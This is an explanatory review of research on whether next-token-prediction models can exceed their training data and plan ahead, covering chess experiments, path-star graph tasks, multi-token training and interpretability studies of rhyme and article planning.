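Changing how a program picks tokens from a model's predictions can improve the model's play without changing its training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They made three sets of games from about a billion that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a small transformer on each set to predict the next character of the game record. The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

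In testing, the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely one. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

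At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500, better than every player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the best players in its data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't do so at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, drawing in proportion to the probabilities can never beat the best player in the data. If k players contribute equally to every position, a perfectly trained model's probabilities are the average of theirs. Writing R for the average quality of a player's moves, this gives

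R(model) = [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] / k ≤ R(best player)

Choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a majority vote. Suppose three players each blunder in a different third of all positions. In every position, two of the three find the right move, so the model gives it a probability of two thirds. If the model draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, it plays the right move two thirds of the time, as often as each player does, but if it always chooses the most likely move, it plays the right one every time.

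In the real games, the improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

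The vote fails when everyone makes the same mistakes, which may be why the third model didn't improve. Its training games had less varied moves than those of the other two models. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They also say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The experiment shows that a model can outplay the best player in its training data, but it doesn't show that a model can outplay the best human, because a rating of 1500 is well below master level.

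Maia is a family of chess programs, each trained on human games at a fixed rating. A LessWrong commenter on the GPT-N post had already noted that the weaker versions seemed to play much better than the people they imitated.

### Combining what different writers know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work from errors in play to gaps in knowledge. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and used simulated experts to write paragraphs about it. Then they trained language models on the paragraphs and tested the models on the facts.

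In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The correct answer can be the most common one even if only about 20 percent of the experts give it, because the wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives.

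Real people often share misconceptions, so a vote can also go wrong. But people tend to write more about what they know. Lawyers, for example, comment on law more often than other people do. In a second experiment, each expert knew just 1 or 10 percent of the facts but was more likely to write about facts from areas they knew well. With enough experts, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. This gain doesn't depend on a low temperature. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it assumed that every expert contributes equally on every question, and here the knowledgeable ones contribute more.

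The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country the town is in. The model has to combine the two facts to name the person's country of birth. After training on 80,000 examples that combined facts known to the same expert, a model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple statistical shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step, so that each step was a fact some expert had known.

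A model can therefore know more than any of its sources, and can sometimes draw a conclusion that none of them could have drawn alone. But in all three experiments, people (or simulated people) had already supplied the pieces that the model combined. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

Finzi and colleagues come closer to that question. They argue that, contrary to the common view, a model can do more than match the process that produced its data. No predictor can have a lower expected loss than the true process, but one with limited computing power may have to learn things that the process never used. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Moving shapes emerge that aren't in the rules. A predictor with too little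 computing power to just apply the rules would do better to learn what kinds of shapes there are and how they behave.

They tested a related idea on Lichess games by changing only the order of the text. Some models saw the moves first and then the final position, which can be worked out by playing through the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it, much as a model that sees 8051 has to predict 83. The second order was harder to predict, but the models also learned more from it, by the researchers' estimate of how much structure a model has absorbed from its data. A high score doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. The difference appeared only with enough computing power, probably because models trained with little learned just the surface statistics that both orders share.

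## Can a system learn to plan by predicting one token at a time?

Planning a text means choosing earlier parts to fit what comes later. A crime novelist usually decides who the murderer is before writing the first chapter, and plants clues to match. A base model has to give probabilities for the first word before any later word exists, and it is trained only to predict the next word well. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan describe a small but growing belief that such a model can only improvise.

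They also point out that "next-token prediction" refers to both teacher forcing during training and autoregressive generation afterward, and that the two can fail separately. A model might learn to plan but make mistakes when continuing its own text, or it might never learn to plan.

### What the chain rule guarantees

By the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts, even if their writers composed them out of order.

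Suppose someone writes two-word phrases by picking the second word first. They pick "sea" 60 percent of the time and "rose" 40 percent. Before "sea" they put "blue" 90 percent of the time and "red" 10 percent. Before "rose" they put "red" 75 percent of the time and "blue" 25 percent. The result is "blue sea" 54 percent of the time, "red rose" 30 percent, "blue rose" 10 percent and "red sea" 6 percent. A next-token predictor can produce the same mixture from left to right, and you couldn't tell from the phrases which method was used. It starts with "blue" 64 percent of the time (54 + 10), then follows "blue" with "sea" about 84 percent of the time (54 / 64).

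So the format doesn't rule out planned text. But in the example, the figure of 0.64 already takes the writer's choice of ending into account, and calculating it required adding up the possible endings. A long text has an enormous number of possible endings. The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but a network of realistic size may not be able to calculate them, and gradient descent may not find a network that can.

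### Do errors add up?

A well-known argument against autoregressive generation, which Yann LeCun has made in lectures, is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the probability that it writes n tokens without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, the chance of 200 correct tokens in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000.

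The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, most tokens may be nearly certain and a few difficult. If only 10 of the 200 tokens carry a 1 percent risk of error and the rest carry almost none, the chance of getting all 200 right is about 90 percent.

The formula also assumes that the model can't recover from an error. Suppose it corrects 95 percent of its errors. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.05 percent per token, and the chance of having none in 200 tokens is again about 90 percent. Even if the model never corrects itself, other software can check each step and go back when one fails.

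Finally, the formula assumes there is only one right answer, so any departure from it is an error. That holds for a telephone number, but a letter or a proof can continue correctly in many ways after an unexpected word.

Bachmann and Nagarajan add that even where the formula holds, it describes how a model fails to carry out a plan. A model that picks the right next step 99 percent of the time has learned most of what it needs. They were more worried that training might not produce an accurate next-token predictor.

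### What a model with the lowest possible loss can do

In December 2025, Xinyuan Cao and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain conditions, a model that is good enough at predicting one token is also good at producing many in a row.

The proof uses distinguishers, which are yes-or-no tests for telling a model's writing from real text. A distinguisher receives the opening of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. It might check whether the brackets in a line of code match, or whether a sum is correct. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones, averaged over every position in the document. If a distinguisher flags 12 percent of the model's continuations and 2 percent of the real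 ones, its advantage is 0.10.

Any successful distinguisher, with advantage α, can be used to improve the model. The model's probability for each k-token continuation that the distinguisher flags is multiplied by e^(−α), and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 0.1, the flagged continuations lose about a tenth of their probability relative to the others. Since the model was producing them too often, it now fits real text better. Cao and Vempala prove that the loss falls by at least α²/(4k) per token. The bound is divided by k because stretches of k tokens overlap, so the adjustment can only start at every kth position.

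In the example with rates of 12 and 2 percent, suppose k is 10 and the rates are the same at every position. The adjustment then lowers the loss by about 0.0095 nats per ten-token stretch, or 0.00095 per token, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.00025.

The adjusted model is still a next-token predictor. To get the probability of a token, it adds up the adjusted probabilities of all k-token continuations that start with that token. Cao and Vempala show how to build this model as a slightly larger network that contains both the old model and the distinguisher.

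This means that if a small distinguisher can tell a model's output from real text, a slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher up to a chosen size can have an advantage greater than ε. Researchers can test for this by training models of two sizes and comparing their losses, without having to find a distinguisher.

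For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.01/40 = 0.00025 nats per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss starts at about 10.8 nats and can't fall below zero, so at most about 43,000 increases in size can each lower it by that much. If the developers pick the starting size at random from a range of about 430,000 sizes, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the first comparison will show a drop in loss smaller than the threshold.

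The theorem is relevant to planning because later tokens show whether the earlier ones were good choices. Suppose the training texts contain ten-token derivations that a small network can check. A model that meets the threshold for ε = 0.1 can produce faulty derivations at most ten percentage points more often than the texts do, on average, so it has to start most derivations in a way that lets it finish them correctly.

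The required size of the network also doesn't depend on the length of the document. This only partly answers the argument about accumulating errors, because each test begins with an opening from a real document, so the guarantee covers just k tokens of the model's own writing at a time.

Cao and Vempala's result has several other limits:

- It applies to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a fixed set of working values forward, and not to transformers.
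- It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss at each size, which gradient descent might not do. It also leaves open how much training text this would take.
- The network's running time can grow exponentially with k, because it may have to go through every possible continuation before giving a probability. With 50,000 tokens and k = 10, there are about 10⁴⁷ of them.
- It guarantees only a match with the training texts, mistakes included.

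The long running time is probably unavoidable for some texts, such as Yudkowsky's lists of products followed by their prime factors. A small distinguisher can check the factors by multiplying them and testing whether they are prime. By the theorem, a fairly small network exists that passes this check, but computer scientists believe that for large numbers any such network would take impractically long to run. Writing from left to right can make a task much harder, even though the chain rule holds.

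### A task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that training can go wrong even when the problem is easy. It uses a path-star graph, which has a central point and several arms of equal length. Take one with two arms, each of five points if the center is included:

- 7, 31, 4, 88, 52
- 7, 65, 12, 40, 9

The model receives the eight links between neighboring points in random order (4–88, 7–65 and so on), followed by the starting point, 7, and the goal, 52. It has to write the path between them, which is 7, 31, 4, 88, 52. Every graph has new random labels, so the model can't just memorize a map.

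The model's only real decision is whether to go to 31 or 65 after 7. Working backward from 52 makes this easy. The only link to 52 comes from 88, the only link to 88 comes from 4, and the link to 4 comes from 31. A model that traced this route internally before writing anything would always choose the correct arm.

But teacher forcing allows a shortcut. When the model is learning to predict 4, the correct 31 is already in its context, so it only has to find the link that starts with 31. It can predict 88 and 52 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

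Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later points is close to zero, so training on them no longer teaches it to work backward. It could still learn to do so from the step after 7, but this is difficult because it has to combine three lookups, and if any is wrong, its answer is no better than a guess. Getting two of the three right therefore doesn't lower the loss. If there were ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one combination in 1,000 would help, and each extra point on the arm would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

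Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent model. They trained each one on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with two arms of five points, the models found the right path 49.8, 48.9 and 48.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They had reached essentially perfect accuracy on the training data for all but the graphs with the most arms, so a poor fit to that data doesn't explain the result.

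The table shows results for GPT-2 Large with three kinds of training. In reversed training, the model learned to write the path from the goal back to the start. In "teacherless" training, the researchers replaced the true earlier points with dummy tokens, which removed the shortcut.

| Arms | Points per path | Guessing | Standard | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
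| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Reversed training is also next-token prediction with teacher forcing, and it worked almost perfectly. Teacherless training was less reliable. With it, GPT-2 Large learned to solve several graphs, the small transformer learned only the simplest one, and Mamba learned none.

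To check that the models used the shortcut, the researchers put a randomly chosen neighbor of the starting point into the context. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that neighbor's arm to the end at least 95 percent of the time, even when it was the wrong one. When the researchers instead supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 points with little loss of accuracy. So nearly all the failures came from the first choice, not from errors accumulating along the path.

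Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. In their example, a hero's friend seems to betray him and later turns out to be a double agent. A model could learn to predict this explanation from the betrayal that precedes it without learning that the author planned the betrayal with the explanation in mind. It would then write arbitrary twists and make up reasons for them afterward. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure carries over to ordinary text.

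### Training models to look further ahead

One remedy is to train the network with extra outputs that predict the tokens after the next one, a method called multi-token prediction. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms of five points. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 percent however much data they used. When they trained the model to predict one additional token, accuracy reached 100 percent with 500,000 examples.

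In testing, both models wrote their answers one token at a time using the same procedure, so the failure came from the training rather than from that procedure.

Huang and colleagues also worked out why the extra token helps, using a two-layer transformer and paths of only three points. At the starting point, the model has to predict both the middle point and the goal that follows it. The goal is in the question, so the first layer soon learns to attend to it. The second layer can then find the point that links to the goal, which is the middle point. With next-token training, the first layer gets no separate signal for the goal, so the two layers have to learn the method together.

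The researchers then removed the shortcut by using binary trees, in which the path branches at every step, so knowing the previous point is no longer enough to predict the next one. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training was still better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. This suggests that the shortcut explains only part of the gap. The gap was even wider on 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The model trained to predict the next token solved 10.4 percent of the problems, compared with 87.5 percent for the model trained to predict seven tokens at once.

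Some developers already train large models this way. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 as examples, though DeepSeek-V3 uses a short look-ahead, mainly to generate text faster. "Next-token predictor" doesn't quite describe even the first stage of such models' training.

Another approach lets the model do more computation before it chooses a token. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a network feed its internal state back into itself for several steps before choosing a token, and trained each of these steps to predict a later token. This might help with a puzzle like Sudoku, where the first empty cell may seem to allow either 1 or 3, but must be 1 if a later cell in the same row can only be 3.

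Accuracy on small four-by-four Sudokus rose from 78 percent with next-token training to 93.5 percent, and on full nine-by-nine Sudokus from 12.5 to 35.5 percent. The gain on mazes was small, from 18.5 to 21.5 percent. The researchers also gave another model the same number of extra steps but didn't train those steps to predict later tokens. It scored 86 percent on the small Sudokus and no better than the standard model on the full ones, so extra computation alone wasn't enough for the harder puzzles.

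Teoh, Tomar and colleagues at Microsoft Research added a different task to next-token training in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). Their model also learned to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token. Trained on only the original 200,000 examples, it solved close to 100 percent of path-star graphs with up to seven arms of seven points. Multi-token training fell short of this.

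They also tested models on number puzzles called Countdown, where the errors illustrate a lack of planning. In one puzzle, the model has to make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, which it can do with 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Most of the calculation errors came in the final equation. A model that had started badly could no longer reach the target, so it wrote a false equation that ended with the right number. Models trained to predict the next token solved 33.1 percent of these puzzles, compared with 58.7 percent for the best version of the new method.

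The benefit almost disappeared with ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and gave them standard multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy was 58.8 percent with next-token training and 59.2 percent with the best version of their method, while multi-token training brought no improvement. These tests aren't designed to measure planning, and larger models might benefit more. Still, these results don't suggest that next-token training handicaps models on ordinary text as severely as it does on path-star graphs.

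### Keeping the objective and changing the data

Other researchers got models to solve the task with ordinary next-token training. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later piece of the path and inserted it, between special markers, before the first step. In the example above, the model might see 4 and 88 before it had to predict 31. They mixed these altered examples with normal ones. They didn't change the network's architecture, and they used the standard loss, except that it ignored the opening marker.

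On paths of five points, accuracy rose from the level of guessing to 100 percent, even with 20 arms, and the trained model didn't need to write a preview first. On paths of ten points, accuracy was about 50 percent when the model wrote the path directly, but 91 percent when it first generated its own preview.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the original task is badly constructed. Any of several small changes made it learnable with teacher forcing:

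- hiding or replacing some of the true points in the context
- training on branching trees and testing on stars
- using any point on the arm as the goal, and not only the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths

The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that all four changes break the problem into smaller ones. If the goal is two points from the center, the model needs only one lookup to find the first step. Once it has learned this, it can add a second lookup and then a third. The original task presents only the full problem, so the model has no easier version to start from.

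Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the difficult part. In one experiment, the model had to list the first and last points of every arm in matching pairs before writing the path. It identified both groups of points but usually couldn't match them, even though matching only requires following links, with no choices to make. The fixes worked on small graphs but became unreliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous.

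Nagarajan later helped show that the same kind of graph can be easy for a model that has memorized it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the individual links of one huge path-star graph until its weights stored the whole graph. They also trained it on the full paths to some of the end points. The model could then write the paths to other end points, though it had never seen those paths in full. This worked even on massive graphs.

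This should have been very hard if the model stored each link as a separate fact, because it would have had to chain many links to find the first step. But the model's internal representations placed points near each other if they were close on the graph, including points that never appeared together in training. Choosing an arm then became more like checking which neighbor is nearest to the goal. The researchers don't fully understand why training produces this arrangement.

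Standard transformers can even learn the original version, in which the graph is in the prompt. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) generated new graphs throughout training, up to 50 million per run, and trained the model to predict the description of the graph as well as the path. With enough examples, the models reached perfect accuracy.

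Trainin and colleagues found that learning slowed dramatically or stalled when they counted only the loss on the path and left out the loss on the description. More data alone may not be enough, because Frydenlund's models failed on the basic task even with 100 million new examples, though they were also much smaller. Training on the whole sequence is closer to how developers train base models, which predict every part of a document.

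The accuracy of these transformers rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. The first came when they learned to follow single links, and the second when they could combine links to choose an arm. The number of examples they needed grew steeply with the size of the graph. Diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, needed far fewer examples. They began at the goal and filled in the path backward, which avoided the difficult choice of arm. When the researchers asked both kinds of model for only the first step, the difference disappeared, because the diffusion models had benefited from an easier order and were no better at looking ahead.

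### The objective, the order or the task?

The failure on path-star graphs comes from a combination of causes. Next-token training does little to teach the model to look ahead when the true earlier tokens make the later ones easy to predict. The data puts the hardest step first. The model has no easier versions of the task to learn from, and 200,000 examples are too few to make up for this. Changing any one of the first three conditions can be enough for the model to succeed on small graphs, so the failure doesn't show that next-token training can't teach a model to plan.

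But training on several future tokens produced better planners than next-token training did with the same data and the same kind of network, even where the shortcut wasn't available. On a hard enough problem, a method that needs vastly more examples may never succeed in practice.

This also explains how Cao and Vempala's theorem can be true even though the models failed. On a new graph with two arms, a model that can only guess has an average loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the first step. A model that worked backward would have a loss near zero. A simple distinguisher could also detect the guessing model by checking whether its paths end at the goal, since about half of them don't. The guessing model is therefore far from the lowest possible loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

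Training can fail to reach the lowest loss in two ways. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models reached almost perfect accuracy on their 200,000 training graphs, presumably by memorizing the first steps, which didn't help with new graphs. Frydenlund's models were always trained on new graphs, so they couldn't memorize them, but gradient descent still didn't find the solution. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network for the whole training distribution, which rules out both problems.

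It is less clear how often ordinary text creates the same problem. Frydenlund expects the problem to be weaker or absent in more complex tasks, because such small changes removed it. Ordinary text is also more varied than the original path-star data, with short problems as well as long ones, worked solutions, and articles that state their conclusions first. This variety may give a model the easier steps it needs, and researchers have found signs of planning inside language models trained on such text.

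## Do language models work out later words before they write them?

Despite its name, next-token prediction also trains a transformer to do computation that helps it predict later tokens. The network does computation at every token in its context, and attention lets the computation at later tokens use the results from earlier ones. Suppose a model attends to the tenth token while predicting the fiftieth. Back-propagation traces the loss on the fiftieth token back through that link, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make the computation at the tenth token more useful for the later prediction.

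Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum over pairs of positions in a text:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂(loss at position j) / ∂(weights as used at position i)

The gradient determines which way the optimizer moves each weight. The terms in which i and j are equal train the model to predict the token right after position i. The other terms train the computation at position i to help with later predictions.

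### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues then ran the first direct test of how much those other terms matter. They considered two reasons why earlier computation might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is no use for the next token but may be useful further on. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the computation that helps most with the next token happens to help with later ones too. For example, in "The keys to the old cabinet are", if the model computes at "keys" that the subject is plural, this helps it predict the next word, which could have been "are", and also helps it predict "are" five words later.

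To separate the two, the researchers trained models without the terms in which j is greater than i. They called this myopic training. A myopic model can still use the results of earlier computation, but the loss on a token no longer trains that earlier computation. A normal model must be pre-caching if its loss is much lower than a myopic model's.

They first tried this on an artificial task that demands pre-caching. Each position had a random number and a random switch. When the switch was off, the model only had to output the current number, but when it was on, the model had to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result and add up the sines. A small two-layer network would struggle to calculate ten sines at once, but it can calculate one at each position and store it. The normally trained models did this even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the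 time, so about 90 percent of the stored sines were never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use any computation from earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context without any training to prepare for later tokens, which favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But in tests of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training generally widened as the models grew.

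These experiments used stretches of only 64 tokens, and the Pythia models had already been trained normally before the comparison began, so the results may understate or overstate what happens in a large model trained from scratch. Pre-caching is also broader than planning. A model that stores a sine for possible later use is preparing for later tokens, but it hasn't selected any later words.

### Why a readable future isn't a plan

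Another way to look for planning is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers often use a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict something from those activations. A probe's success at predicting what the model will write later doesn't by itself prove that the model has already planned it.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) defined planning this way in *Parascopes*. They recorded the activations of a Llama model with 3 billion weights at the breaks between paragraphs, and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them. Their two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. A model given no text scored 0.20, and one given the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. The researchers acknowledge that a powerful enough decoder might infer a plan that isn't there.

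In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reject defining planning by whether a probe can predict a model's later output. A probe could easily predict the output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that model doesn't need to plan. Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses.

To test whether models choose a later word in advance, researchers asked them to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. Before a model wrote anything, a probe could often predict which of four common animals it would choose. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations contained the plan, the other animal should have appeared, but it did in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The probe may have succeeded because the opening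 of a story makes some animals more likely, whether or not the model has settled on one. The words leading up to the animal were also usually generic. For example, "A small, curious" could introduce a fox or a mouse.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea, and this representation causes the model to write it.
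- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the forward condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably does nothing to prepare for "Austin".

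### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence that meets both conditions comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024. To make its activations easier to read, they trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million "features". Many of these features respond to a single recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound. They used this network to form hypotheses, then tested them by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

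Anthropic researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write word by word "without much forethought".

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude end the line with other rhyming words much more often, and it reworded the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a "green" feature from another poem, but only if they added it at the line break.

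The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the added word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, the first line was about the moon's gentle light, and Claude originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both new lines, the earlier words lead naturally to the new ending.

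The study shows that this kind of planning happens, but not how common it is. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan. They also say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produced the ability.

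### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in simpler sentences, using five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The 458 examples covered professions and everyday objects, and 353 of them needed "a".

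A model that always chose "a" would therefore be right 77 percent of the time without planning, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. All five models chose "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, but their accuracy varied greatly in the cases that needed "an".

| Weights | Chose "an" when it was right | Planning features active when "an" was right |
|---|---|---|
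| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Many when the model succeeded, far fewer when it failed |
| 14 billion | More than 80 percent of the time | Many in both cases |

The planning features are those that represent the coming noun while the model is still at "is". Switching them off made "an" less likely in cases a model had gotten right. Raising them to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely in cases it had gotten wrong, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect on examples that needed "a", which a model can get right by defaulting to "a".

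To test whether the "accountant" feature simply makes "an" more likely by association, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker than when the other features could change too, so the planning features must work largely through them, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The researchers also found similar planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where it is much less plausible that the model treats the words as one long word, as it might with "an accountant". In this task, small models often got the number right but the verb wrong, writing "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result early enough to choose the right verb.

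The ability didn't extend to Spanish, where models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Even the best model chose "la" in no more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features.

The base versions of the models were slightly better than the post-trained versions at choosing "an", so next-token training appears to be enough for this kind of planning. But only the post-trained models learned to choose "is" reliably in the "is" or "are" task. The researchers suggest this is because the task involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasizes.

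### Weak planning in couplets

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest of the five rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

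The researchers found little backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to prepare for a later one. They took second lines that the models had written with and without a push toward a new rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the models complete both versions while pushing them toward the new rhyme. The models found that rhyme about as often with either version, so the altered wording did little to prepare for it. Apparently, a model usually begins the second line without much planning. Near the end, it detects that the line is about to finish and retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers strengthened the features that signal the approaching end of a line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too early.

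The models showed some signs of planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-weight model before it wrote "in the night". But when the researchers used such features to steer the models in ordinary stories, at most 10 percent of the outputs contained the intended word, made sense and adapted the earlier wording to fit.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base models. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. This usually changed the rhyme about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. One model had written "Soaring above where true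 joy will sing", but when steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. If a model had planned to rhyme with "brick", for example, the rest of its second line, "And stood for years, enduring every", should make "trick" a likely ending. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

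The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model toward the new rhyme when it filled in the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues left only the wording to influence the last word, and looked for any effect above chance. Both results could be right if the models prepare for rhymes a little but not reliably. Theme might also explain the more positive result. Lines that end in "-ight" may often be about night or light, so the added activations could have carried a theme as well as a sound, and changed the wording through the theme alone.

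### Where the plan forms

A model can write a rhyme without planning it at the line break, because it can keep looking back at the word it has to rhyme with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models plan at the line break or look back, using three model families with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after the break. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

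Replacing the line-break activations had a strong effect in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, where the researchers could change the rhyme only by replacing the activations at the rhyming word itself. As with the animals in the stories, the information at the line break was readable, but these models didn't use it. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 percent figure is imprecise, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest was large.

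In Gemma-3-27B, the information reached the line break through five attention heads, which are units that carry information from one token to another. Replacing only what these five heads carried had about 90 percent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

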